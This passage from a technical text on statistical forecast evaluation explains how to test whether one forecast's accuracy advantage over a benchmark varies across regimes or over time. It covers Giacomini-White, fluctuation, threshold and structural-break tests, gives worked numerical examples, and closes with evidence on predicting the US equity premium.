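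| Crisis | 12 | −3.0 | 11.5 | −0.26 |
| Crisis minus calm | | −3.5 | 11.6 | −0.30 |

The standard error of the difference is √(8²/108 + 40²/12), or 11.6, so the t-statistic is about 0.3 in absolute value, far below 1.96. It grows with the square root of the sample length, so reaching 1.96 would take about 420 years of such data. Even then, the test would miss the difference about half the time. In a single decade, the estimated difference would have to be about 23 points to be significant, which is 23% of the benchmark's mean squared error of 100 in a crisis.

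The regression needs standard errors that allow the variance to differ between regimes. The ordinary formula assumes one variance for all months, and here it would give a standard error of about 4.4 instead of 11.6. Crisis months are rare and volatile, so pooling the variances makes the crisis mean look much more precise than it is.

### Why separate tests are not enough

Many studies test each regime separately and compare the results. This can suggest a difference between regimes where there is none, or hide a real one. Suppose the mean loss differential in the decade above had been +1.7 in both regimes. The t-statistic would be 2.2 in calm months and 0.15 in crisis months, so the model's advantage would be significant only in calm months. The estimated advantage is the same in both regimes, and the test results differ only because the crisis mean is so imprecise.

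The means in two regimes can differ significantly from each other even when neither differs significantly from zero. For example, if the means are +1.5 and −1.5, each with a standard error of 1, their t-statistics are only 1.5 and −1.5. The difference is 3 with a standard error of 1.41, so its t-statistic is 2.1.

*Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) studies forecasts of stock-market factors, which are the returns on groups of stocks with a shared trait. It recommends that researchers who claim a relation depends on the regime test directly whether it is equal across regimes. For nonlinear models, it recommends testing the difference between regimes in how much the models reduce forecast loss on new data. Siliverstovs found more significant results in recessions than in expansions, which suggests a difference but doesn't test for one.

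Reporting accuracy by regime is useful because it shows the size of any differences between regimes. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) tests models on daily stock and currency data from 2020 to 2025, gives results by regime, and uses Diebold-Mariano tests to compare forecasts. Testing whether differences between regimes are larger than chance would produce also requires comparing the regimes with each other.

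### How much data each part needs

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the smaller or more volatile part of the sample, so no fixed number of forecasts is enough in every case. In the example, crisis months contribute 133 to the squared standard error of the difference and calm months contribute 0.6, so adding a century of calm months would barely improve the precision. Detecting the difference takes about 500 crisis months, however many calm ones there are.

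Bauer and Kazak measured this effect in simulations with 500 forecasts. A test within a single state detected a given advantage in 66% of samples when the state covered half of the dates, but in only 33% when it covered a fifth.

The number of months can also overstate the evidence, because months in the same recession share many of the same shocks. Siliverstovs's 34 recession months come from three recessions, so in some respects they are closer to three observations than to 34. Results for each recession should appear next to the pooled figure so that readers can see whether one recession accounts for it.

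A long-horizon forecast may span both parts of the sample. A twelve-month forecast made in June 2007 covers about six months before the recession began and six months after. When twelve-month forecasts are made every month, eleven straddle each boundary. The US recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 lasted eight months each, so no twelve-month forecast falls entirely inside either one.

When a forecast's horizon includes both recession and expansion, the researcher can label the forecast by the state at its origin, which suits a test of whether the label would have been useful in real time. For diagnosis, the researcher can replace the 0-or-1 indicator with the fraction of the horizon spent in recession. Dropping these forecasts separates the parts more cleanly but excludes the turning points.

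However the sample is divided, forecasts on either side of a boundary may share some of the same surprises, so the two parts may not be independent. A single regression over all dates in their original order can account for this dependence by using a long-run variance, but separate tests on each part can't. Joining the crisis months end to end would also wrongly treat the last month of one recession and the first month of the next as consecutive.

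### The Giacomini-White test

The regression on regime indicators is closely related to a more general test, which Giacomini and White (2006) introduced in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether the loss differential is zero on average. The Giacomini-White test asks whether its expected value is zero given everything known when the forecast is made:

expected loss differential at t + 1, given the information at t = 0, for every date t

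If the conditional hypothesis is true, nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will be more accurate. In the calm and crisis example, the average loss differential is zero when crisis months make up one-seventh of the sample, so the null hypothesis of the Diebold-Mariano test is true. But anyone who knows that next month will be a crisis month should expect the benchmark to do better, so the conditional hypothesis is false.

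Nobody can test against everything known at a given date, so the researcher chooses a few variables, called the test function. For two regimes, these are a constant and the crisis indicator. The researcher multiplies each loss differential by each variable and averages the products over all dates. If the hypothesis is true, each average should be close to zero. The test statistic combines them as

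W = n × z̄′ Ω⁻¹ z̄

where n is the number of forecasts, z̄ is the list of averages and Ω is the estimated variance matrix of the products. The researcher compares W with a chi-square distribution, which has as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With a constant as the only variable, this is a test of equal accuracy on average. With two regimes and one-step forecasts, W is essentially the sum of the squared t-statistics in the table, 0.65² + 0.26² = 0.49. The 5% threshold is 5.99.

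The test function must use regime labels that were available in real time, because the hypothesis concerns what the forecaster knew. A researcher can still compute W with NBER recession dates, which are announced after the fact, but a rejection then shows only that, in hindsight, the forecast's accuracy differed from the benchmark's in at least one regime.

The test's power also depends on the choice of variables. In the working-paper version, Giacomini and White (2003) warn that the test may have little or no power if the researcher leaves out the variable that predicts the loss differential. Adding many irrelevant variables also reduces power. They suggest business-cycle indicators and measures of recent relative performance as candidates.

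Rejection does not establish that accuracy is unstable. A model that beats its benchmark by the same amount in every regime also violates the hypothesis, because its expected loss differential is never zero. Testing for stability requires testing whether b is zero in the regression above.

Rejecting equal accuracy also doesn't show which regime is responsible. Giacomini and White propose using the fitted relation to choose the next forecast. With two regimes, this means choosing the model that had the lower average loss in the current regime. Bauer and Kazak simulated a case in which one model was clearly better in the first regime and very slightly worse in the second. The test rejected equal accuracy in 99% of samples. In about 40% of samples, it rejected and the rule then chose the wrong model for the second regime, because the evidence came almost entirely from the first. Bauer and Kazak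 recommend a separate test within each regime before choosing a model there. The combined test is more likely to detect a difference when the models differ in accuracy in both regimes. With moderate differences of equal size and opposite sign, it rejected in 86% of samples, compared with 66% for a test within one regime.

### Problems with the conditional hypothesis

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, raise a more basic objection. Let the benchmark forecast f, the model forecast g and the outcome be y. With squared error, the loss differential is

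(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g)

If the forecasts differ, the expected value of this expression is zero only when the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. If the benchmark forecasts a return of 1% and the model forecasts 2%, the true expected return must be 1.5%. When the researcher re-estimates the coefficients the next month, both forecasts change, and the true expected return must move to the new midpoint. Nothing in a market would make expected returns follow a forecaster's estimation errors. To simulate data that satisfied their hypothesis, Giacomini and White had to make the forecasts first and then set each outcome to the midpoint plus noise.

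The strict hypothesis is therefore almost certainly false, even before looking at the data. It is still useful to test the weaker hypothesis that the loss differential averages zero within each regime, but this requires a different variance estimate. The original test does not correct for serial correlation because one-step loss differentials are uncorrelated over time under the strict hypothesis. They can be correlated under the weaker one, partly because neighbouring forecasts come from overlapping estimation windows.

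Zhu and Timmermann show that this matters when shocks are skewed. In one set of simulations with 100 forecasts and 30-observation estimation windows, the original statistic rejected a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy about 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the Diebold-Mariano test with a standard correction rejected it about 12% of the time. Their alternative divides the sample into calendar blocks and applies a t-test to the block means, treating each mean as one observation. With two blocks, it rejected 5% of the time, but its power is low because a t-test on two observations needs a statistic above 12.7 to reject. The method also assumes that the loss differential behaves the same way throughout the sample, so it can test overall accuracy but not stability.

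Forecasting several periods ahead makes over-rejection more likely, because overlapping horizons add serial correlation. In simulations of forecasts two and three periods ahead, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, found that the Giacomini-White test with standard software settings rejected a true hypothesis between 8% and 16% of the time. Using 400 forecasts instead of 50 reduced the over-rejection but did not eliminate it.

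Chen and Lai avoid estimating the long-run variance. They take the running total of each product's deviations from its mean and measure how much that total varies. This spread depends on the same unknown variance as the average being tested, so dividing one by the other cancels the variance. Their two-variable version rejected between 4% and 6% of the time. It sometimes had less power than the Giacomini-White test, though part of that test's apparent power came from rejecting too often.

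### When the threshold is unknown

These tests require the researcher to know where one regime ends and another begins. The test of Odendahl and colleagues estimates the threshold from the data. Its basic model is

loss differential = μ + θ × (1 if S ≥ γ, otherwise 0) + noise

where S is the state variable and γ is the unknown threshold. The mean loss differential is μ below the threshold and μ + θ above it. Other versions let accuracy change gradually around γ, or make it depend on how far S is from γ in either direction.

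The null hypothesis is that μ and θ are both zero. If it is true, there is no threshold, so γ has no meaning and the usual chi-square critical values do not apply. The researcher instead calculates a test statistic for every candidate value of γ, usually between the 15th and 85th percentiles of S. This range keeps at least about 15% of the dates on each side of the threshold, which can be as few as seven or eight forecasts in a sample of 50. The final statistic can be the largest of these values, their average, or an average that gives more weight to large values.

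Odendahl and colleagues obtain the critical values by simulation. The researcher fits the model at each candidate threshold, multiplies each date's contribution to the fit by a random number with a mean of zero, and recalculates the final statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets when there is no real advantage in either state. The 5% critical value is the level that 5% of the simulated statistics exceed. If the loss differentials are serially correlated, neighbouring dates share some of their random numbers.

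The test rejects too often in small samples. The following table shows how often it rejected a true hypothesis at a nominal 5% level when the forecasting models used 50-observation estimation windows.

| Statistic | 50 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 200 forecasts | 1,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10.2% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Weighted average | 11.8% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Largest | 14.0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 6.0% |

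The threshold test is useful when accuracy depends on a state that changes often. In one set of simulations, the model was better in one state and worse by the same amount in the other, and the state was drawn independently each period. The threshold test's power rose quickly with the size of the difference. A test of average accuracy had no power because the average difference was zero, and a test based on rolling averages had none because any long run of consecutive dates was split about equally between the two states. Odendahl and colleagues note that a rolling test might do better if the state were persistent, as most economic conditions are. But the threshold test also had more power in simulations that used actual US GDP growth as the state variable. When the model's advantage was constant, the threshold test was almost as powerful as the test of average accuracy.

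Like the Giacomini-White test, this test can reject because of a constant difference in accuracy. When Odendahl and colleagues added consumer credit to a forecast of industrial production, the test rejected at the 5% level, but the estimate of θ was only 0.005, with a t-statistic of 0.42. Consumer credit made the forecasts slightly worse in both states, so the rejection was not evidence of unstable accuracy.

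After a rejection, they recommend comparing each model's own errors in the two states. Adding data on job vacancies to the forecast of industrial production helped when financial conditions were tight. Both forecasts had much larger errors in those months, but the errors of the forecast with vacancies grew by less. (They also applied the test to stock returns, where the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, did better when GDP growth was low. A later section covers this result.)

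### When the states are hidden

A threshold test needs an observed state variable, but sometimes there is no good candidate. Fossati's test applies a Markov-switching model directly to the loss differential:

loss differential = μₛ + σₛ × noise

The hidden state s is 0 or 1, and each state has its own mean and standard deviation. The model estimates the probability of staying in each state from one period to the next. The researcher can test whether both means are zero, in which case the forecasts are equally accurate throughout, or whether the means are equal, in which case relative accuracy is stable.

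Fossati argues for this approach because good performance may be too brief for other methods to detect. US recessions typically last less than four quarters, so a rolling average mixes them with the expansions on either side. In simulations based on actual US recession dates, with 124 quarterly forecasts, the overall and rolling tests had no power to detect a model that was better only in recessions. The Markov-switching test could detect it without using the dates. With 50 forecasts, that test rejected a true null hypothesis too often in two of three designs, but with 74 or more its size distortions were small.

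Odendahl and colleagues are more cautious, because if there is only one state, the probabilities of moving between states have no meaning and the standard theory behind the test no longer applies. Specialised tests deal with this, but they depend on assuming the right distribution for the data. If a researcher assumes a normal distribution but the loss differential has fat tails (more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce), a mixture of two normal distributions can fit the data better than a single one. The test then indicates two states where there is only one. Squaring forecast errors makes extreme values more likely, so Odendahl and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for loss differentials than for ordinary economic data.

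Fossati's model lets the variance differ between states, partly to avoid the first difficulty. If the variances do differ, the states stay distinct even when their means are equal. This may also help with fat tails, since a high-variance state can account for extreme values in both directions. It helps less when the extreme values mostly have the same sign, because a few large gains can then look like a separate state in which the model is better.

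Fossati's application shows how little data such a state may contain. It compares forecasts of US output growth from 1987 to 2010 from a benchmark that used only past growth and a model that added a measure of economic activity and an estimated probability of recession. The test rejected equal accuracy. In one state, the model's mean advantage was 24.7, with a standard error of 6.1, and in the other it was almost zero. But Fossati notes that the favourable result came from only four quarterly observations in two recessions. The 2001 recession, also in the sample, did not contribute. Four observations are too few to justify relying on the reported standard error or expecting the same advantage in the next recession.

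## Which tests detect changing accuracy when the dates are unknown?

The threshold test in the previous section searches for the value of a state variable at which accuracy changes. A researcher without a state variable in mind can instead search for dates when the model's advantage over its benchmark appeared, disappeared or reversed. Several tests do this, but they test different hypotheses, so their rejections don't all mean the same thing.

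### Three hypotheses about the loss differential

| Hypothesis | Expected loss differential | Tests | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy at every date | Zero at every date | Fluctuation, one-time reversal | Accuracy differed at some date, perhaps by a constant amount |
| Equal accuracy on average | Averages zero over the sample | Diebold-Mariano with local demeaning | One forecast was better over the sample as a whole |
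| Constant accuracy, possibly unequal | The same at every date | Sup-Wald, UDmax | Relative accuracy changed |

If the expected loss differential is +1 in the first half of the sample and −1 in the second, accuracy is equal on average but not constant. If it is +1 at every date, accuracy is constant but unequal, so rejecting equal accuracy at every date doesn't show that accuracy was unstable. The same limitation applies to the Giacomini-White and threshold tests.

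### The fluctuation test

Giacomini and Rossi (2008), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, proposed following two models' relative performance through time instead of averaging it over the whole sample. Their fluctuation test has five steps:

1. Calculate the loss differential at each of the P dates in the evaluation sample.
2. Choose a window share, such as 0.3, and multiply it by P to get the window length, m.
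3. Estimate the long-run variance of the loss differential, σ², from the whole evaluation sample.
4. For every run of m consecutive dates, calculate F = (mean loss differential in the window) × √m / σ.
5. Take the largest absolute value of F, and reject equal accuracy if it exceeds the critical value for the chosen share.

F is a Diebold-Mariano statistic for one window, except that σ is estimated from the whole sample. For a share of 0.3, the two-sided 5% critical value is 3.012. Researchers usually plot F against the middle date of each window, with horizontal lines at the positive and negative critical values. Where F crosses a line, the plot shows which forecast was more accurate and roughly when.

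Suppose a sample has 200 months, and the expected loss differential is +4 in the first 100 and −4 in the last 100. The noise is independent across months, with a standard deviation of 8. The expected differential averages zero over the whole sample, so a Diebold-Mariano test can't detect the change. With a window share of 0.3, each window has 60 months. In a window entirely within the first half, the expected value of F is 4 × √60 / 8 = 3.9, which is above the critical value of 3.012.

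The usual threshold of 1.96 would reject too often, because it limits false rejections to 5% only for a single window chosen in advance. The sample has room for three non-overlapping windows with a share of 0.3. If their means are independent and the forecasts are equally accurate, the chance that at least one statistic exceeds 1.96 is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A threshold of about 2.39 would bring this back to 5%. The test also covers all the overlapping windows in between, any of which could produce a large value by chance, so the threshold rises to 3.012. A smaller share allows more separate windows and therefore needs a higher threshold.

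The best window length depends on how long the model's advantage lasts. If the advantage is δ for L months and zero otherwise, the largest expected F is δL/(σ√m) when the window is longer than L, and δ√m/σ when it is shorter. For a 30-month episode, a 60-month window gives 3.9 × δ/σ and a 30-month window gives 5.5 × δ/σ. But the shorter window has a higher rejection threshold, and the normal approximation is less reliable for a mean of fewer observations. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, note that in Giacomini and Rossi's simulations a share of 0.1 distorted the test's size, while larger shares had less power to detect instability. Researchers should fix the share in advance, because trying several and reporting the most significant result would again produce too many false rejections.

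*Implementing tests for forecast evaluation in the presence of instabilities* (Rossi and Soupre, 2017) provides a Stata command for the test, and Krueger wrote a version in R. The R documentation describes the test as analyzing whether the ranking of two forecasts is stable over time. This is slightly misleading, because the test would also reject if one model were always ahead by the same amount.

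### The one-time reversal test

Giacomini and Rossi's other test looks for a single lasting change. For each candidate date t, the researcher calculates

DM² + C(t)²

where DM is the Diebold-Mariano statistic for the whole sample and C(t) is the t-statistic for the difference between the mean loss differentials before and after t. Both use the same full-sample estimate of σ. The test statistic is the largest of these sums, leaving out candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample.

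The DM term detects a constant advantage, and the C(t) term detects a change in the advantage. In the 200-month example, DM is about zero. At month 100, the difference between the means is 8 and its standard error is 8 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 1.13, so C is about 7.1 and its square is 50. When the C(t) term causes a rejection, the date of its peak estimates when the change happened. The lead doesn't have to reverse, despite the test's name, and a model whose advantage fell from 8 to zero would give the same value of C.

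This test suits a sudden and permanent change, such as one that follows a new exchange-rate policy. It is less suitable for a temporary episode in the middle of the sample, because the means before and after any single date may be similar. The fluctuation test is better at finding a temporary episode that lasts about as long as the window.

### Why a larger change can be harder to detect

Both tests divide by an estimate of σ. Martins and Perron (2016), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, show that a change in accuracy can inflate this estimate so much that the tests miss the change.

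In the 200-month example, the true variance of the noise is 8² = 64. The standard estimator subtracts only the overall mean, which is zero, so the shift from +4 to −4 counts as noise and adds 4² = 16 to the variance. Neighbouring months are almost always on the same side of the break, so the shift also adds nearly 16 to each covariance between nearby months. A common estimator gives these covariances weights that decline steadily to zero at lag q, so the shift adds about 16q in total to the long-run variance. If q is 5, the estimated long-run variance is about 64 + 80 = 144, and the estimate of σ is 12 instead of 8. In a window that lies entirely in the first half, the expected F falls from 3.9 to about 2.6, which is below the critical value.

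A larger change doesn't solve the problem. If the shift is ±Δ and Δ is very large, the noise hardly matters and F approaches

Δ√60 / √(qΔ²) = √(60/q)

This is about 3.5 when q is 5. When q is 8, it is about 2.7, and the test can't reject no matter how large the change is. Automatic rules for setting q make this worse, because they set it higher when the data look more persistent, and a large shift in the mean makes the data look very persistent.

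Martins and Perron repeated Giacomini and Rossi's simulations with a variance estimate that allowed for serial correlation. When accuracy changed two-thirds of the way through the sample, the power of the fluctuation test with a window share of 0.3 peaked at about 85%, then fell to about 70% as the change grew. With a share of 0.7, its power never rose much above 15%. When accuracy changed one-third of the way through the sample, the power of the one-time reversal test levelled off at about 60%.

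Giacomini and Rossi had reported better power because they assumed that the loss differentials were serially uncorrelated and used the ordinary variance. If that assumption is false, the tests can reject a true null hypothesis too often. In one check by Martins and Perron, each loss differential had a correlation of 0.75 with the one before it. With the number of lags fixed at two, all the tests rejected a true null hypothesis about 70% of the time. When the lags were chosen automatically, the fluctuation and one-time reversal tests rejected it 5–10% of the time. Krueger's R function uses zero lags by default, so users whose loss differentials are serially correlated need to change this setting.

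Martins and Perron recommend testing directly for a change in the mean loss differential. Their sup-Wald test calculates, for each candidate date,

W = (reduction in squared deviations from allowing a different mean after that date) / σ²

and takes the largest value. It estimates σ² after removing a separate mean on each side of the candidate date, so a single break no longer counts as noise. In the example, allowing a break at month 100 reduces the sum of squared deviations by about 200 × 16 = 3,200. Dividing this by 64 gives 50. With the inflated variance of 144, the C(t)² term in the one-time reversal test would be only about 22.

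The sup-Wald test removes only one break, so any others can still inflate the variance. The UDmax test allows up to five. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that reduce the squared deviations most and divides the resulting statistic by the number of breaks. It then takes the largest of these results. In the simulations, the power of the UDmax test always rose towards 100% as the change grew. The power of the sup-Wald test did so in most designs but levelled off below 100% in others.

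Neither test can detect a constant advantage. Martins and Perron therefore suggest starting with one of them and, if it doesn't reject, using a test of average accuracy. They say the size of this sequence is slightly below 5%, but that figure includes only false rejections at the second step. If the two tests are independent, the chance of a false rejection at either step is 5% + 95% × 5%, or nearly 10%. Running each test at the 2.5% level would keep this chance just under 5%.

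A change in relative accuracy doesn't mean the model was ever useful. In Giacomini and Rossi's data on the British pound, the UDmax test detected a highly significant change, but the exchange-rate model had no significant advantage even in its better subperiod.

### Testing average accuracy when accuracy moves

Some researchers only want to know whether one forecast was better on average, even if its lead varied. The Diebold-Mariano test seems suited to this, but it has the same problem with the variance. Harvey and colleagues, whose 2024 paper the first section mentioned, show that when the expected loss differential moves over time, the estimated long-run variance is approximately

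σ² + (1 + 2bλ)V

Here V is the variance of the expected loss differential over time, b is the bandwidth (which controls how many lags count) and λ is a constant that depends on the weights. Standard theory requires b to increase with the sample size, so the estimate grows without limit whenever V is above zero. The test statistic and the test's size therefore both shrink towards zero if the forecasts are equally accurate on average.

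The solution is to subtract a local mean instead of the overall mean when estimating the variance. The local mean for each date is a weighted average of the loss differentials around it, with the most weight on the nearest dates. The numerator of the test statistic is still the overall mean loss differential, so the modified test is still a test of average accuracy.

In one simulation, the expected loss differential moved smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5 around the middle of the sample, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With 150 uncorrelated observations and a nominal level of 5%, the ordinary test rejected the true hypothesis of equal average accuracy 0.1% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the modified test.

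The ordinary test rarely rejects a true hypothesis, but it also misses real differences in accuracy. Harvey and colleagues compared two forecasts of UK house price growth from 1991 to 2023, one based on the ratio of rents to prices and the other on past growth alone. Using absolute errors for forecasts of the next quarter's growth, the one-sided p-value for the past-growth forecast being more accurate was 0.211 with the ordinary test and 0.036 with the modified one. With squared errors, neither test found a difference. The two tests mostly agreed for forecasts of US output growth, where relative accuracy varied less.

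The modified test is less reliable when the loss differentials are strongly serially correlated, because the local mean then also follows some of the noise. With 150 observations, the test rejected a true hypothesis up to 7.4% of the time in such cases, and up to 7.9% of the time when volatility changed sixfold during the sample. Harvey and colleagues also point out that the result applies only to the sample tested, since the average could differ over other dates.

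### Episodes that last only a few dates

A single extreme date can hide a consistent advantage in the rest of the sample. Suppose one of the P loss differentials, D, is so large that the others hardly matter. The mean is then about D/P. The estimated variance is about D²/P, so the standard error of the mean is about √(D²/P)/√P = D/P. The Diebold-Mariano statistic is the ratio of the mean to its standard error, so it is about 1 however large D is.

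Iacone and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasts of US nominal GDP growth in the current quarter. They compared a survey of professional forecasters with a forecast of no growth, a very weak benchmark. From 2000 to 2019, the Diebold-Mariano statistic was 7.27 in the survey's favour. When they added the first three quarters of 2020, it fell to 1.92, below the critical value of 2.032. Yet the survey's relative accuracy had improved, with its root mean squared error falling from 22% to 16% of the benchmark's. The largest fluctuation statistic also fell, from 5.83 to 2.49, and was no longer significant.

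Two alternative tests can be used for very short episodes of changed accuracy. Donald Andrews's S test is for a known date. It measures how far that date's loss differential is from the mean, squares this deviation, and rejects stability if the result is above the 95th percentile of the squared deviations at the other dates. The MAX procedure is for an unknown date. It divides the sample into a training period, which the researcher assumes to be stable, and a later monitoring period, and rejects stability if the largest squared loss differential is in the monitoring period. If nothing has changed, the probability of rejection is roughly the monitoring period's share of the sample, so monitoring the last 4 of 80 dates gives a significance level of about 5%.

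The following table shows how often each test rejected in simulations with 80 dates. Two forecasters saw the same predictor with measurement error, and the variance of one forecaster's measurement error was four times as large on the dates shown.

| Dates on which accuracy differed | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation | S | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 100% | 98.6% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Last 20 | 54.7% | 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
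| Last one only | 4.7% | 3.4% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

The S test and the MAX procedure compare dates with one another, so they can't detect a constant difference in accuracy. They also assume that the loss differential has the same distribution throughout the stable period. This assumption is a serious limitation for financial data, because a volatile month can produce an extreme loss differential even if the forecasts' expected accuracy is still equal.

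Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the main comparison. This gives a clearer picture of normal times, but the excluded periods may be the most expensive for an investor. Reporting the results both with and without those periods is safer.

Some episodes are too short for the ordinary fluctuation test but last longer than one or two dates. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, adapt the test to these episodes by using a window whose share of the sample shrinks as the sample grows. Their rule of thumb sets the window length at 0.3 × P^0.65, which gives 41 dates out of 2,000, or 10 months out of 240. With such short windows, F behaves roughly like the largest of many independent normal draws, so a formula gives the critical value. This approximation treats each window's mean as normal, which may be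 inaccurate with only ten months of data, especially if the loss differentials have fat tails.

A short enough window also keeps the effect of estimation error small compared with the ordinary noise. When forecasters estimate their coefficients from past data, the errors in those coefficients carry over into the loss differentials and can distort both the Diebold-Mariano test and the fluctuation test. Outsiders often can't correct for this because they don't know how the forecasters fitted their models. Demetrescu and colleagues applied their test to survey forecasts of the US economy and found that these typically beat simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions.

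### Tests for forecast breakdown

The tests so far compare two forecasts. A forecast breakdown test instead uses one model's losses to assess its absolute accuracy. In 2009, Giacomini and Rossi proposed comparing a model's average loss on new data with its average loss on the data used to fit it. A model usually does somewhat worse on new data even if nothing has changed, because its coefficients were fitted to the old data. The researcher can subtract a correction for this.

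*Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that if the model is fitted only once, comparing its average loss on the old data with its average loss on the new data is equivalent to testing for a change in average loss at the known date that separates them. If the change came at another date, at least one of the averages mixes losses from before and after it, which reduces the test's power.

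Two tests search for the date when accuracy changed. The Total Loss UDmax test applies the UDmax test to a single series that joins the losses on the old and new data. The Double sup-Wald test looks for a break only in the losses on the new data. Both repeat the search with different dates separating the old data from the new, and take the largest result. In *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, Casini (2017) instead divides the new data into blocks.

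Perron and Yamamoto advise fitting the model once on early data and never updating it. This is usually a poor way to forecast, but it makes changes easier to detect. A model that keeps updating its coefficients adapts after a change, so its losses rise and then gradually fall back.

Models that use the last value of the series can hide a change almost completely. Suppose that the average level of a series jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. A model that always forecasts 0 has much larger losses from then on, but one that forecasts the previous value makes only one large error, at the jump. Fitting a model with a lagged value to data that contain such a jump pushes the lag's coefficient towards 1, so the model behaves much like one that forecasts the previous value. The lasting change in the series then appears in the losses as a single spike, which a test for a change in average loss is unlikely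 to detect.

In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, only the Total Loss UDmax and Double sup-Wald tests, with the model fitted once, gained power in every design as the change in accuracy grew. Perron and Yamamoto also tested two deliberately crude models of monthly oil prices from 1986 to 2011, a period with obvious shifts in the price level. Both tests rejected stable accuracy at the 1% level for both models, while the 2009 test, applied at two separation dates, almost never rejected it.

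A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become less useful. Changes in volatility alone make absolute accuracy unstable (see the second section), so a breakdown test on returns may show little more than a change in market volatility. To decide whether to replace the model, the researcher needs to compare its losses with those of an alternative.

### Scanning intervals of unknown length

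The fluctuation test requires the researcher to choose a window length and examines one forecast horizon at a time. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a test that searches over the start date, duration and horizon together. They wanted to know whether data on individual UK prices ever improved forecasts of inflation 1 to 24 months ahead.

The null hypothesis is that the benchmark is at least as accurate as the model in every month and at every horizon. Rejecting it therefore supports the claim that the model was more accurate in some month at some horizon, whereas rejecting equal accuracy could mean that the model was less accurate. The researcher can also swap the two forecasts and run the test again, and both versions may reject if each forecast was more accurate in some periods.

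For each interval and horizon, the test calculates

T = S / (n^(1/2 − γ) × Q^γ)

where S is the sum of the loss differentials in the interval (using absolute errors), n is the number of months, and Q is the sum of squared deviations from the interval's mean. The test statistic is the largest value of T. When γ is zero, T is S/√n, which makes no adjustment for how variable the loss differentials are within the interval. When γ is 1/2, T is S/√Q, which adjusts for this fully. Full adjustment is dangerous in short intervals, because a few loss differentials can be very similar by luck, making Q tiny and T huge. Chen and colleagues set γ to 0.1 after running simulations based on their own data, so a different dataset may need a different value.

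They searched all intervals of 6 to 12 months. The 215 months of data contain 1,449 such intervals, which gives 34,776 combinations of interval and horizon across the 24 horizons. To allow for such a wide search, they simulated the critical value with random multipliers, much as the threshold test does. Each month has the same multiplier at every horizon, which accounts for the correlation between horizons.

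The fluctuation test uses a single variance estimate for the whole sample, and its theory assumes long windows. Chen and colleagues report that in simulations with intervals as short as the ones they use, existing tests rejected far too often, while their scan's false rejection rate stayed close to the nominal level. However, their theory requires that the model's expected advantage changes little relative to the noise within each interval.

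In the UK data, the scan found intervals in which the forecast based on individual prices was better. Comparing average errors showed that its advantage over a benchmark based only on past inflation came after 2020. The evidence is strongest in the interval with the largest T, but the forecast's average gain there probably overstates its true advantage, because the search tends to select intervals in which chance also improved the forecast's accuracy. A scan of 6- to 12-month intervals can also miss a small advantage that lasts for years, so Chen and colleagues combine it with a test over the full sample.

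### Choosing a test for financial data

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Did the model's advantage over the benchmark change? | UDmax, or sup-Wald if there was at most one lasting change |
| Was one forecast better on average, even if its lead varied? | Diebold-Mariano with local demeaning |
| When was each forecast ahead, if the lead changed slowly? | Fluctuation |
| Was there any difference, either constant or with one lasting change? | One-time reversal |
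| Did accuracy change for only a few dates? | S if the dates are known, MAX if they aren't |
| Was the model ahead for some period of unknown length? | Interval scan |
| Did one model's own losses change? | Total Loss UDmax |

The researcher should choose the question before looking at the results, because running all the tests and reporting whichever one rejects would produce far more than 5% false rejections.

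Changing volatility is a particular problem for the fluctuation test. Suppose the loss differential has a standard deviation of 8 in calm months and 40 in crisis months, as in the previous section, and the two forecasts are always equally accurate. In a 240-month sample with 24 crisis months, the overall standard deviation is about 14.8. If all the crisis months fall within one 72-month window, the standard deviation of F in that window is about 1.6 instead of 1. F then exceeds 3.012 in absolute value about 6% of the time in that window alone, which is more than the 5% allowed for the whole search. Demetrescu and colleagues have a version of their test that allows for slowly changing volatility, but volatility may change too suddenly in a crisis for that version to be reliable.

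Low power is an even bigger obstacle for stock returns. F has an expected value of 3.012 in a 120-month window only if the mean loss differential is about 0.275 times its standard deviation. Under the assumptions in the first section, even a forecaster who knows the predictable part of returns exactly needs an R² of about 25% to reach that level, and the earnings-price ratio discussed there has an R² of only 0.43%. A fluctuation test of a realistic return forecast will therefore usually fail to reject, whether or not the forecast's accuracy has changed.

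## How stable has accuracy been in financial forecasting?

Tests for changing accuracy have little power for stock returns, so researchers also check whether each relation looks the same in separate periods, such as the first and second halves of the data. The longest record is for the US stock market.

### The US equity premium

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus a short-term interest rate. Researchers have tried to predict it with dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates, inflation, share issues and many other variables. Welch and Goyal tested the best-known predictors with the same methods on US data to 2005, in some cases starting in the 1870s, and compared the forecasts with the premium's historical mean.

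They found that most of the models performed poorly for about thirty years, even when fitted to the full sample. For many predictors, the earlier statistical significance came entirely from the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–1975, especially the shock years.

One episode can matter this much because the loss is the squared error. Suppose the benchmark forecasts a premium of 5% and a model forecasts zero, in a year when the premium turns out to be −35%. The benchmark's loss is 1,600 and the model's is 1,225, so the loss differential is 375. The annual premium has a standard deviation of about 17.8 points, so the benchmark's loss in an average year is about 317. A forecast that is five points lower in one crash year therefore gains more than a perfect forecast would in an average year.

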